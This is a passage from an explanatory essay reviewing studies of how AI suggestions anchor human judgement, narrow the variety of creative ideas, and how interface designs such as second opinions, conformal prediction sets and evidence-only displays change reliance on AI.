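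Participants were told that the data did not record who had left, so they had to construct a substitute label. Without guidance, the agent would typically define "likely to leave" using some of the same variables that it then used to make the predictions. For example, if it labels everyone who works long hours as a leaver, a model given people's hours will "predict" leaving almost perfectly. The resulting accuracy, above 90%, does not measure how well the model predicts who actually leaves. Of the 15 participants who submitted a trained model, 11 submitted one with this flaw, known as label leakage.

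Experts more often broke the task into parts, questioned assumptions and examined the agent's output, while novices more often handed over important decisions and had trouble evaluating the result. People who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to submit invalid work. Participants who trusted the agent more felt more confident and less burdened, but their work was no better. Participants' stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed, which is another reason to observe reliance directly.

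Ma and colleagues present these findings as hypotheses for larger studies. With 20 people, one unusually careful data scientist can affect the results, and thinking aloud in front of a researcher may have made everyone more careful than usual. If the pattern holds, it is compatible with the Anthropic trial. Expertise helps people find flaws such as label leakage, but an analysis based on yield per hectare is sound, so an expert who checks it will find nothing wrong.

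Experts don't always defer to AI, and their expertise doesn't always protect them from error. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues gave AI predictions too little weight. In an older study of 50 professional mammogram readers, which The Transmitter also describes, the six most skilled detected fewer of the difficult cancers when they used a computer aid. If the researchers chose those six by their unaided scores in the same study, part of the drop would be regression toward the mean.

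Records of everyday use suggest that people keep control of the larger decisions, but the trial gives a reason to doubt this. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an automated classifier to analyse about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attributed about 70% of planning decisions, including the choice of approach, to the user. Sessions by users with at least intermediate expertise ended in verified success 28% to 33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. Success meant that users achieved what they set out to do, so it doesn't show where their aims came from. The classifier could credit an analyst with the decision to use difference-in-differences because she typed the instruction, even if she would have typed the opposite had the coin flip given her the other AI suggestion.

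## Do AI suggestions narrow the ideas people produce?

People who use AI to come up with ideas often produce ideas that resemble the AI's and therefore each other's. Someone working alone is unlikely to notice the similarity, because their own ideas may be as good as before or better. The analysts in the Anthropic trial chose between two options, but there are many good ways to design a chair or invent a story, and a group of people using AI may find fewer of them.

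### Design fixation

Designers had a version of this problem before AI. Jansson and Smith (1991) asked student designers for ideas for products such as a car-mounted bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind people and a spill-proof disposable coffee cup, and showed some of them a picture of an existing solution. The students who saw the picture produced about as many designs as the others, but they copied features of the example, including some that violated the brief. Jansson and Smith called this design fixation, a "blind adherence to a set of ideas or concepts". Telling students to avoid the example's faulty features didn't reduce fixation, although similar instructions have worked in some later experiments.

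Copying a flaw from an example is better evidence of bias than copying a good feature, because a designer who copies a good feature may be learning from the example. But a student might also copy a flaw after assuming that the researchers approved of everything they showed.

Selective accessibility could explain fixation, because the example's features would come to mind more easily and designers would build on them. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, describe a similar process in which examples activate concepts that people then use without realising where they came from. But the match with anchoring is inexact, because on Strack and Mussweiler's account people test whether the anchor could be the true answer, and a task like "design a coffee cup" has no true answer.

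### AI images and chair designs

In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024) gave 60 people with some design experience 20 minutes to sketch avatars for a kind, intelligent chatbot. Everyone saw an example avatar, a cute robot with 14 features that the researchers could look for in the sketches. A third worked without help, a third could use Google Images and a third could use the image generator Midjourney.

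In the researchers' statistical model, a typical sketch shared about 24% of the example's features when people had no help, 33% when they had Google Images and 35% when they had Midjourney. Both tools seem to have increased fixation, but the difference between them is too small to show that Midjourney increased it more than Google Images did.

The study also reports that people with AI produced fewer and less original sketches, but the evidence for this is weaker. The AI group made 92 sketches, or 4.6 each, the same as the average for all 60 participants. Under the study's statistical model, there is about a one in four chance that AI didn't reduce the number at all. As for originality, 14% of the other participants had drawn the same type of sketch as a typical unaided one, compared with 17% for a typical sketch made with AI.

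Midjourney wasn't given the example, but participants passed on its features through their prompts. More than half of the 117 prompts mentioned a robot or chatbot, and 44% of the resulting images showed humanoid robots like the one in the example. Sketches tended to have more of the example's features when the images generated before them did too (a correlation of 0.56). The correlation doesn't prove that the images influenced the sketches, because someone with robots in mind will both ask for them and draw them.

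One participant moved away from robots by typing "goddess" into Midjourney, then drew three similar women's faces that closely followed its images. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call this fixation displacement. Their fixation score doesn't detect it because it counts only features of the original example.

Lin and Xie (2026), in *Stimulating or constraining creativity?*, had 41 second-year design students in China sketch chairs for ten minutes under each of three conditions, in varying order. Three experts who didn't know which condition a sketch came from rated its originality. The averages were roughly:

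| | Distinct ideas | Originality (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Image search | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| AI images | 2.2 | 2.9 |

The drop in the number of ideas was statistically reliable. Originality was reliably lower with AI than with image search, but not reliably lower than with no aid. Fixation may not be the main reason the students produced fewer ideas, because they also had to write prompts and look at the results within the same ten minutes, and most had never used AI for design ideas before. More practised users might lose less time.

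### Better stories that are more alike

The best-known study of whether AI makes different people's ideas more alike used GPT-4, which is now well out of date. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. Some could request one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, others could request up to five, and the rest wrote unaided. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had used AI.

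Stories by writers who could request five AI ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness (roughly, how publishable the story was) than stories written without help. The writers who scored lowest on a word-association test of creativity gained the most, while the highest scorers gained little or nothing.

Doshi and Hauser compared the stories using embeddings, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Access to AI ideas raised a story's similarity to the average of the other stories in its group by 0.7 to 0.9 points on a 100-point scale. This increase is larger than it sounds, because the scores of all the unaided stories fell within about 8 points of each other. The stories written with AI access were also about 4 points closer to the AI's ideas, so the writers had evidently used them.

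An invented example shows how every individual can improve while the group's ideas converge. Five parents each suggest a fundraising event for a school, and a teacher scores each suggestion out of 10:

| | Alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Parent 1 | Cake sale, 4 | Quiz night, 7 |
| Parent 2 | Sponsored walk, 5 | Quiz night, 7 |
| Parent 3 | Car wash, 5 | Quiz night, 7 |
| Parent 4 | Plant swap, 6 | Quiz night, 7 |
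| Parent 5 | Talent show, 7 | Silent auction, 8 |

Every parent scores higher with AI, and the average rises from 5.4 to 7.2. But the number of different ideas falls from five to two. If the school needs one event, the AI has helped, because the best idea scores 8 instead of 7. If it needs three different events over the year, the parents working alone can supply a talent show, a plant swap and a car wash, which total 18. The parents with AI can supply only two events, which total 15.

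Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma, in which each person gains from something that leaves the group worse off. Their novelty ratings may overstate what writers would gain if everyone used the AI. Each rater read only six stories, so a plot that seemed new to them might not seem new to an editor who has read a hundred like it.

Convergence can be much more extreme. Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?* describes a reanalysis of an experiment in which people invented a toy using a fan and a brick. Only 6% of the ideas from people using ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100% from people without it, and several people independently called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". This task produced one of the most striking results, so it shouldn't be taken as typical.

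### Is AI the cause, or any shared source?

People who consult the same search engine also converge on similar ideas. *Thinking outside the box means thinking outside the search engine* reanalysed an experiment in which people listed uses for objects with or without Google. The researchers combined individual answers into imaginary groups of up to 40 people. As the groups grew, those without Google increasingly produced more distinct uses than those with it.

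A simple calculation shows why group size matters. If *n* people each pick one idea at random from a pool of *N*, the expected number of different ideas is:

- *N* × (1 − (1 − 1/*N*)ⁿ)

If two people each draw an idea at random from a pool, they will almost always get different ideas, whether the pool contains 10 or 100. Forty people will get about 10 different ideas from a pool of 10, but about 33 from a pool of 100. An experiment with small groups could therefore miss a loss of variety that would be large across millions of users.

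AI ideas don't always make people's ideas more alike. In an experiment by Gilbert and colleagues (2024), more than 800 people saw ideas from ChatGPT or from earlier participants, then came up with an idea of their own. People who saw many AI ideas produced a more diverse set than people who saw none, and their individual ideas were no more or less creative. By contrast, Doshi and Hauser found that access to AI ideas made individual stories more creative but made the stories less diverse as a set.

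The comparison groups may explain part of the disagreement. In this experiment, participants who saw no AI ideas still saw other people's ideas, which can also cause fixation, whereas the unaided story writers saw no ideas at all. The participants also couldn't ask the AI to work on their own idea. *Generative AI and Creativity*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found that results on creativity vary widely between studies, so the amount of convergence probably depends on the tool and the task.

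### Does it help to think first?

If seeing AI ideas causes fixation, people might avoid it by coming up with their own first. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people for ideas to support a health claim, for example that urine can make a jellyfish sting worse. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, while the rest had to write at least three ideas first.

| | AI-first | Human-first |
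|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Overlap with the AI's ideas | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Confidence in own creativity (1 to 7) | 4.6 | 5.3 |

The difference in overlap was statistically significant, but the differences in the number of ideas (p = 0.063) and in the variety of each person's own ideas were not.

The human-first group's lower overlap is weaker evidence against early AI help than it looks. Their final lists could include the three or more ideas they wrote before seeing any from the AI. The AI couldn't have influenced those ideas, so the group would have scored lower even if the AI had the same effect on both groups once it appeared. The overlap score also rises with the number of AI suggestions a person receives, so people who requested more would score higher even if they copied no more closely. A fairer test would compare only ideas written after the AI became available,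 and would also require the AI-first group to write a minimum number of ideas.

Even so, it makes practical sense for people to list their own ideas before seeing an AI's, because the AI can't remove what is already on the list. When a question has a correct answer, though, sticking to one's first answer can mean rejecting good advice.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, varied the stage at which people contributed to a story. Each story went through a plan, a draft and two rounds of review and revision. Either a person or GPT-4 Turbo did each step. The researchers measured diversity as one minus the average similarity between stories written from the same prompt:

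| Steps done by people | Diversity |
|---|---|
| All | 0.53 |
| Revisions | 0.40 |
| Plan | 0.36 |
| Draft | 0.28 |
| Reviews | 0.21 |
| None | 0.19 |

Readers rated the all-AI stories as more creative than the all-human ones (5.10 against 4.35 out of 7). Stories that people planned and the AI wrote were about as creative as the all-AI stories and almost twice as diverse.

Fixation isn't the main reason that planning beat drafting, though the result seems to support having people go first. The first drafts were about equally diverse whether a person planned and the AI wrote or the AI planned and a person wrote. The difference appeared later, when the AI revised the stories and removed more of what the human drafters had contributed than of what the human planners had. The people who revised AI drafts also made them much more diverse, so they can't have been strongly fixated on the text. It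 probably helped that their job was to change it.

### Newer models and varied prompts

A newer or better-prompted AI might offer different people different ideas. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, measured the diversity of sets of 100 AI-generated ideas for student products costing under $50. Ideas from human students scored 0.773 on a similar scale:

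| Source of the ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Four companies' models combined | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o, with random personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | 0.756 |
| GPT-4o, solving problems chosen by people | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o | 0.679 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 0.585 |
| o3-mini (2025) | 0.495 |
| GPT-4o, one idea per session | 0.452 |

A persona is an instruction to answer as a particular person, such as a nursing student who works night shifts. Most of the later models did better than the original GPT-4, but o3-mini did worse because it kept suggesting desk organisers.

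The last row may be the most relevant to ordinary users. GPT-4o can avoid repeating ideas when it writes 100 of them in one session, because its earlier ideas are in the context, but it can't do this across 100 people's separate chats. Differences between their prompts should make the ideas more varied, but the participants sketching avatars mostly borrowed words for their prompts from the same brief.

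Deng and colleagues argue that embeddings exaggerate the gap in diversity between people's ideas and AI's because people phrase the same idea in different ways. For example, two pieces of advice to eat more fruit had a similarity of only 0.37, while a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71. But wording can't explain the whole gap, because 80% to 90% of it remained when Terwiesch and colleagues had an AI rephrase all the ideas.

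Deng and colleagues measured diversity by meaning and still found that, by default, AI ideas for fitness products were less diverse than people's. The AI's ideas became more diverse than people's when the prompts combined personas of ordinary people with instructions to draft short titles, make them more different and only then write out the ideas. They found the same pattern with two more recent models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, so better models have not removed the problem for someone who just asks for ideas.

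These experiments measured the AI's ideas rather than those of people using it. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, a 2025 study, reports that personas also make ideas less alike when people work with the AI. Personas can only make ideas more varied across users if different people get different ones, which a company could arrange more easily than its users could.

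### After the tool is gone

Most of these results describe ideas people produced while using the AI, so they don't show whether people would keep producing similar ideas without it. In Vicente and Matute's tissue-sample experiments, people did keep making the AI's errors after it was gone. But they may have learned a rule from the AI's labels, and people don't learn such a rule from a list of story ideas.

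Exposure to ideas can have lasting benefits too. In *Two-Player Alternate Uses Test* (2026), people thought of unusual uses for objects with either a human partner or GPT-4. Those who had seen highly creative ideas did better later. Their ideas could have become both more original and more alike, as the stories did, so a test of lasting effects needs to measure originality and similarity.

Lin and Xie's chair experiment could provide an easy first test of whether AI's influence continues after people stop using it. The order of the conditions varied, so some students worked unaided after using AI and others before. If the influence continues, the chairs drawn unaided afterwards should resemble each other more than those drawn unaided beforehand. This comparison would cover only the first few minutes after using AI. To look for a lasting change, researchers would have to bring people back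 weeks later with a new brief and no AI.

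## Does offering several options or evidence weaken the pull?

People repeat an AI's mistakes less often when they see a rival answer alongside the AI's, or when they see evidence and no answer. In most experiments they also benefit less when the AI is right, so these designs improve accuracy only if the AI is wrong often enough.

Each account of anchoring gives a reason to expect some benefit from offering several options or evidence. If a screen shows a clinician "AI: 70% risk" of sepsis alongside a colleague's estimate of 30%, she has starting points on both sides of her own view. If it lists sepsis, pneumonia and heart failure, she has three ideas to test and, according to selective accessibility, should recall evidence for each. If it shows only the findings, she has no answer to copy.

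### A second opinion

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, asked online workers whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw the verdicts of an AI that judged 15 of the reviews correctly. Some people also saw another worker's verdicts. The researchers chose these other workers by how often they agreed with the AI, which was 77% of the time, about half the time, or 30% of the time.

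Among the 428 people in the first experiment, second opinions reduced agreement with the AI whether it was right or wrong. When the second opinions came from the workers who agreed with the AI most, people accepted its wrong verdicts about 12 percentage points less often and its right ones about 6 points less often. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the smaller drop applied to more verdicts, and accuracy did not reliably change.

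The second opinions were also poor. Judging by the agreement rates that Lu and colleagues give, the three sets of workers were right about 72%, 52% and 42% of the time, so two of the three groups got advice no better than a coin toss. A competent colleague might have helped more. The median participant finished the whole experiment in 176 seconds, or less than nine seconds for each review of nearly 300 words. Most people can't have read the reviews properly, so the results mainly describe how people combine two verdicts when they have barely looked at the evidence.

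People accepted the AI's wrong verdicts less often even when the other worker agreed with the AI. A rival anchor can't explain that, because there was no rival answer. Lu and colleagues suggest that people used the overall level of disagreement to judge how good the AI was. If so, the second opinions lowered trust in the AI generally, without helping people find its mistakes.

In a second experiment, with 516 people, the researchers attributed the same second opinions either to another worker or to a second AI. The label made no reliable difference. Accuracy fell in two of the four groups with second opinions and rose in none. A real second AI could have a different effect, since it might make many of the same mistakes as the first.

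The third experiment let people request a second opinion by clicking a button. Only about a third of those with the button used it, and they used it only slightly more often when the AI was wrong. The most encouraging result comes from 31 people who requested opinions from the workers who agreed with the AI most. They accepted 47% of its wrong verdicts, compared with 61% for similar people without the button, and did not reliably reject more of its right ones. But these 31 people chose to ask, and matching them with others on age, education and similar traits can't remove every difference. As a group, everyone who had the button rejected more of the AI's right verdicts and did not reliably accept fewer of its wrong ones.

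### Ranked lists and prediction sets

A list of possible answers gives the clinician more to consider, but a ranked list still has an answer at the top that she can copy. She may also treat the list as complete. If the list always has three items, she can't tell from its length how confident the AI is.

A prediction set is a list whose length depends on how uncertain the AI is. Designers build it with a method called conformal prediction, which guarantees that the list contains the right answer at a chosen rate. Suppose a hospital wants a rate of 90%:

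- It takes 99 past patients whose diagnoses are known and whose records played no part in training the model. For each, it calculates a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis. A high score means the model was badly wrong.
- It sorts the scores and finds the 90th smallest. Suppose this is 0.85.
- For each new patient, it lists every diagnosis with a score of 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%.

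If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, her score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being no higher than the threshold. Her true diagnosis is on the list exactly when her score meets that condition. If the model gives a patient a 92% probability of pneumonia, the list has one diagnosis. If it gives 40% for pneumonia, 30% for heart failure and 20% for a blood clot in the lung, the list has three.

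The 90% is an average over all patients, so the lists could be right 98% of the time for common illnesses and 60% of the time for rare ones. The guarantee fails if the hospital starts to see a different kind of patient.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) compared prediction sets with fixed-length lists. Each of 450 people did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in a Reddit comment, or saying what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. Some people worked alone, some saw the model's three most likely answers, and the rest saw a prediction set. The two kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often.

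People given prediction sets were more accurate than people given three-item lists in all three tasks. In the emotion task, they scored 59.1% against 55.4%. But the model's first choice alone would have scored 67.2%, and it also beat the assisted people in the task about names.

The sets helped most when they had only one item, but a one-item set is a recommendation. Part of the gain probably came from people following the AI more closely when its confidence was high, which improves how they use its advice without weakening its pull. The experiment had no group that always saw a single answer, so it can't show whether the sets made people less dependent on the model's top answer. It also hid the model's ranking. Researchers could test whether the first item acts as an anchor by shuffling the order and checking whether people choose the same diagnosis more often when it is listed first.

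People do seem to anchor on the list as a whole. In the photograph task, the three-item list left out the right object 5% of the time, but people gave an answer that wasn't on the list only 3% of the time. So in at least two out of five cases where the right object was missing, they must have picked a wrong answer from the list. With some objects that the model recognised badly, such as bandages and batteries, people tended to do worse with its help than without it.

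It is also unclear how a careful person should use a set. The same three diagnoses could mean that the model gives them 34%, 33% and 33%, or 60%, 20% and 17%, and the clinician needs to know which before she can combine the list with her own findings. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) similarly argues that the best way to use a set is not well defined. Calibrated probabilities, where events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, are easier to combine with other evidence, but showing them brings back the number that could anchor the clinician.

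Some designers avoid the problem by letting people choose only from the AI's set of options. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2026) explains that in classification tasks, experts restricted in this way have been more accurate than either experts or the AI alone. The experts don't need to work out when to trust the AI, but they can't correct it when it leaves out the right answer.

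### Evidence without a verdict

The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed dropping the recommendation in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). Most explainable AI tools give an answer and then reasons for it. In his alternative, "evaluative AI", the person chooses which hypotheses to consider, and the system gives evidence for and against each one. This automates part of "considering the opposite", the technique that weakened anchoring among the German car experts.

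Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version using a measure called the weight of evidence:

- weight of evidence = log (how common the finding is if the hypothesis is true / how common it is if the hypothesis is false)

Suppose 60% of patients with sepsis have a high fever, compared with 20% of those without it. The ratio is 3, and its logarithm is positive, so a fever is evidence for sepsis. If 30% of patients with sepsis have normal blood pressure, compared with 60% of the others, the ratio is 0.5 and its logarithm is negative, so normal blood pressure is evidence against sepsis. If the two findings are independent, a patient with both has 3 × 0.5, or 1.5, times her earlier odds of sepsis.

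Le and colleagues asked 302 people whether 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, had sold for a low, medium or high price. The AI was wrong about six of them. One group saw the AI's answer and the evidence for it, a second saw the same evidence without the answer, and a third saw the evidence for all three price bands.

| Chose the same price band as the AI | Answer and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence for every band |
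|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 82% | 59% | 76% |
| When the AI was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |

Hiding the answer made people agree with the AI less often whether it was right or wrong. The gap between the two rows shows how well people told the AI's good answers from its bad ones. It was 8 points with a recommendation, 5 with the evidence alone, and 22 with evidence for every band. The 22-point gap is the strongest result in favour of Miller's proposal, because people became more selective and not just more sceptical. People who saw evidence for every band also took no longer than the other groups. However, no group worked without help, so some of the 53% may be mistakes that people would have made anyway.

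The design with the answer hidden comes from a 2022 study by Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina. They hoped that people who saw only an explanation would think about it more carefully and learn from it. Le and colleagues think the design worked less well with house prices because the explanation did not lead as directly to the answer. In a follow-up where people explained their choices, those who didn't know which price band the evidence supported often ignored the evidence and relied on their own knowledge.

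Misleading evidence can sway people as much as a wrong recommendation. For one house, the evidence favoured "medium" although the true band was "high", and everyone who saw the evidence for all three bands chose "medium". People can also work out what the AI would have recommended by adding up the evidence, because the system picks the band with the greatest total weight. The benefit of showing the evidence may come from making people add it up themselves and notice when two bands are close.

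Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested whether recommendations change how much evidence people require. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. They measured each person's threshold using:

- *c* = −½ × [Z(hit rate) + Z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of real themes a person accepts, the false-alarm rate is the share of false themes they accept, and Z converts each rate to standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who accepts 70% of real themes and 30% of false ones has a *c* of 0. Someone who accepts 50% and 10% has a *c* of 0.64, which means they need more evidence before accepting a theme.

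A bare recommendation lowered the threshold by 0.19 compared with no AI. The drop was similar (0.21) when people could also explore other interpretations, and largest (0.34) when the recommendation came with an explanation. With evidence but no recommendation, the threshold was only 0.09 lower, which could be chance. So evidence may do little to weaken the pull if the recommendation stays on the screen.

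Accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups, and whether the lower threshold was a bias depends on how harmful each kind of error is. People started out strict, so the recommendations seem to have moved them towards the neutral point rather than past it. Benk and Miller give the example of a forensic analyst looking for a suspect, who could harm an innocent person by accepting a false match. For a doctor screening for a treatable disease, a lower threshold might be an improvement. The advantage of evidence alone over a bare recommendation is also uncertain, since the two estimates differ by only 0.10 and each has a standard error of 0.06.

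The extra work was much clearer, as people given only the evidence took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those given only a recommendation. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, acknowledges that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that people may prefer simple recommendations. It recommends the approach for serious decisions where people have time. Miller also accepts that recommendations may be better for decisions made in large numbers.

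When several answers are defensible, the equivalent design would be an agent that makes the best case for each, which the agent in the Anthropic trial did not do. Such an agent could still steer analysts by giving four strong points for one option and one weak point for another, and this might be harder to notice because the agent appears balanced. Designers could reduce that risk with a fixed rule, such as showing every finding above a certain weight, whichever option it supports.

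### Chatbots that only ask questions

A chatbot can also withhold its answer and ask the user questions instead. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), which applies psychology to public policy, tested this on 3,793 British and American adults in August 2025. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) compares four groups. One had no chatbot, one could choose to use a chatbot based on Google's Gemini Flash 2.5, and one had to send it a message before answering. The fourth also had to send a message, but their chatbot had instructions to encourage reflection and not to give answers.

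For the anchoring question, people judged whether the number of babies born in the United States each day was above or below a number that BIT described as random, either 100 or 50,000. They then estimated the true figure, which is about 9,900. Other questions tested whether people stuck with a hotel room because they had already paid for it (sunk cost), and whether they abandoned the more reliable of two routes after one bad journey (outcome bias). A fourth tested whether adding a poor-value magazine subscription put people off the cheapest one (the decoy effect).

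| Size of the effect | No chatbot | Optional | Required | Required, questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random number (change in median estimate) | 24,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Sunk cost (percentage points) | 29 | 23 | 16 | 24 |
| Outcome bias (percentage points) | 32 | 26 | 10 | 25 |
| Decoy (percentage points) | 10 | 18 | 30 | 17 |
| People who finished | 94% | 83% | 70% | 65% |

The chatbot that gave answers almost eliminated the effect of the random number, while the one that asked questions did not reliably reduce it. But the random number came from the question, not the chatbot, so this doesn't show that people resisted the AI. Among those who saw 100, the typical estimate rose from about 600 to nearly 9,000 when they had to consult the chatbot. They probably took its figure, which happened to be good. Its advice on the magazines was bad, and people followed it. It correctly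 warned that the decoy pushes people towards the most expensive subscription, but then called that subscription the most logical choice.

The reflective chatbot had a reliable effect only on a pair of moral dilemmas, where people's answers to two similar cases became more consistent. One reason it did poorly elsewhere may be that reflecting doesn't supply missing facts, such as how many babies are born each day. When BIT took the chatbots away and gave people similar problems about gym classes and a cinema ticket, the groups no longer differed, so neither kind of chatbot seems to have taught a lasting habit.

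All these comparisons are uncertain because so many people dropped out. Most seem to have left because they had to use a chatbot at all, since the version that gave answers lost nearly as many people as the one that asked questions. Those who stayed may have been more patient or more interested in AI. BIT calculated that under worst-case assumptions about the people who left, some of the effects could shrink substantially or reverse.

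### Systems that choose when to help

If recommendations help in some cases and harm in others, a system could learn when to show them. Harvard's engineering school describes a 2026 paper in which Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos used reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns from feedback which actions work best. Their system could show a full recommendation, give part of an explanation or withhold the answer, depending on the user's skill, how much the user enjoys effortful thinking and how confident the AI was.

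In two online experiments, 316 and 964 people chose exercise programmes for fictitious patients. Those whose system had learned to maximise accuracy did better than those who always saw a recommendation with an explanation. In many cases, the person and the system together also did better than either alone, which usually doesn't happen when people have AI help.

Higher overall accuracy doesn't show that people resisted the AI's mistakes any better. A system that shows its answer only when it is confident would improve accuracy even among people who copied every answer they saw. The pull would be as strong as before, but people would be exposed to it mostly when it helped them. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026), which studies a system that learns which information to disclose, reports that the learned policy helped more when people followed its advice, which is consistent with this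 explanation.

Withholding advice might also keep people alert. *When not to help* (2025) simulated a user who loses interest when the AI gives redundant advice on familiar cases and then ignores it on hard ones. The simulated user was right 91% of the time with well-timed advice, 85% with constant advice and 77% with none. This loss of interest was built into the simulation, so the result illustrates the idea but doesn't test it.

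People also adapt to the system. An exploratory analysis in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the help people have already had affects how they use later help. A clinician who notices that the AI gives advice only when its confidence is high may stop checking that advice. The system also needs a record of which past decisions were right, which is simple to get in an experiment with fictitious patients but often impossible in a hospital. The system's owner also chooses what to reward it for. Buçinca and colleagues trained one version for accuracy and another to help people learn, but a shop could train one to increase sales.

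### How often must the AI be wrong?

Whether any of these designs beats a plain recommendation depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose a design makes people *g* percentage points better at avoiding the AI's wrong answers and *l* points worse at accepting its right ones, and the AI is right in a share *q* of cases. The design improves accuracy if:

- (1 − *q*) × *g* > *q* × *l*, or equivalently *q* < *g* / (*g* + *l*)

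The house-price and film-review experiments give these figures:

| Compared with a recommendation | Gain when the AI is wrong | Loss when the AI is right | More accurate if the AI is right less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for every option (Le and colleagues) | 21 points | 7 points | 76% of the time |
| Explanation with the answer hidden (Le and colleagues) | 20 points | 23 points | 46% of the time |
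| Second opinion on every case (Lu and colleagues) | 12 points | 6 points | 66% of the time |

The first two limits are probably too generous, because someone who avoids the AI's wrong price band can still choose the other wrong one. The calculation also assumes that people would treat a more accurate AI the same way, but they would presumably trust it more. The second-opinion row can't be ranked against the other two because the tasks were so different.

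Based on these figures, all three designs would reduce accuracy when the AI is right 90% of the time. Showing evidence for every option would prevent about 2 mistakes in every 100 cases and cause about 6. A hospital might still prefer that design if following a wrong answer does more than three times as much harm as rejecting a right one.
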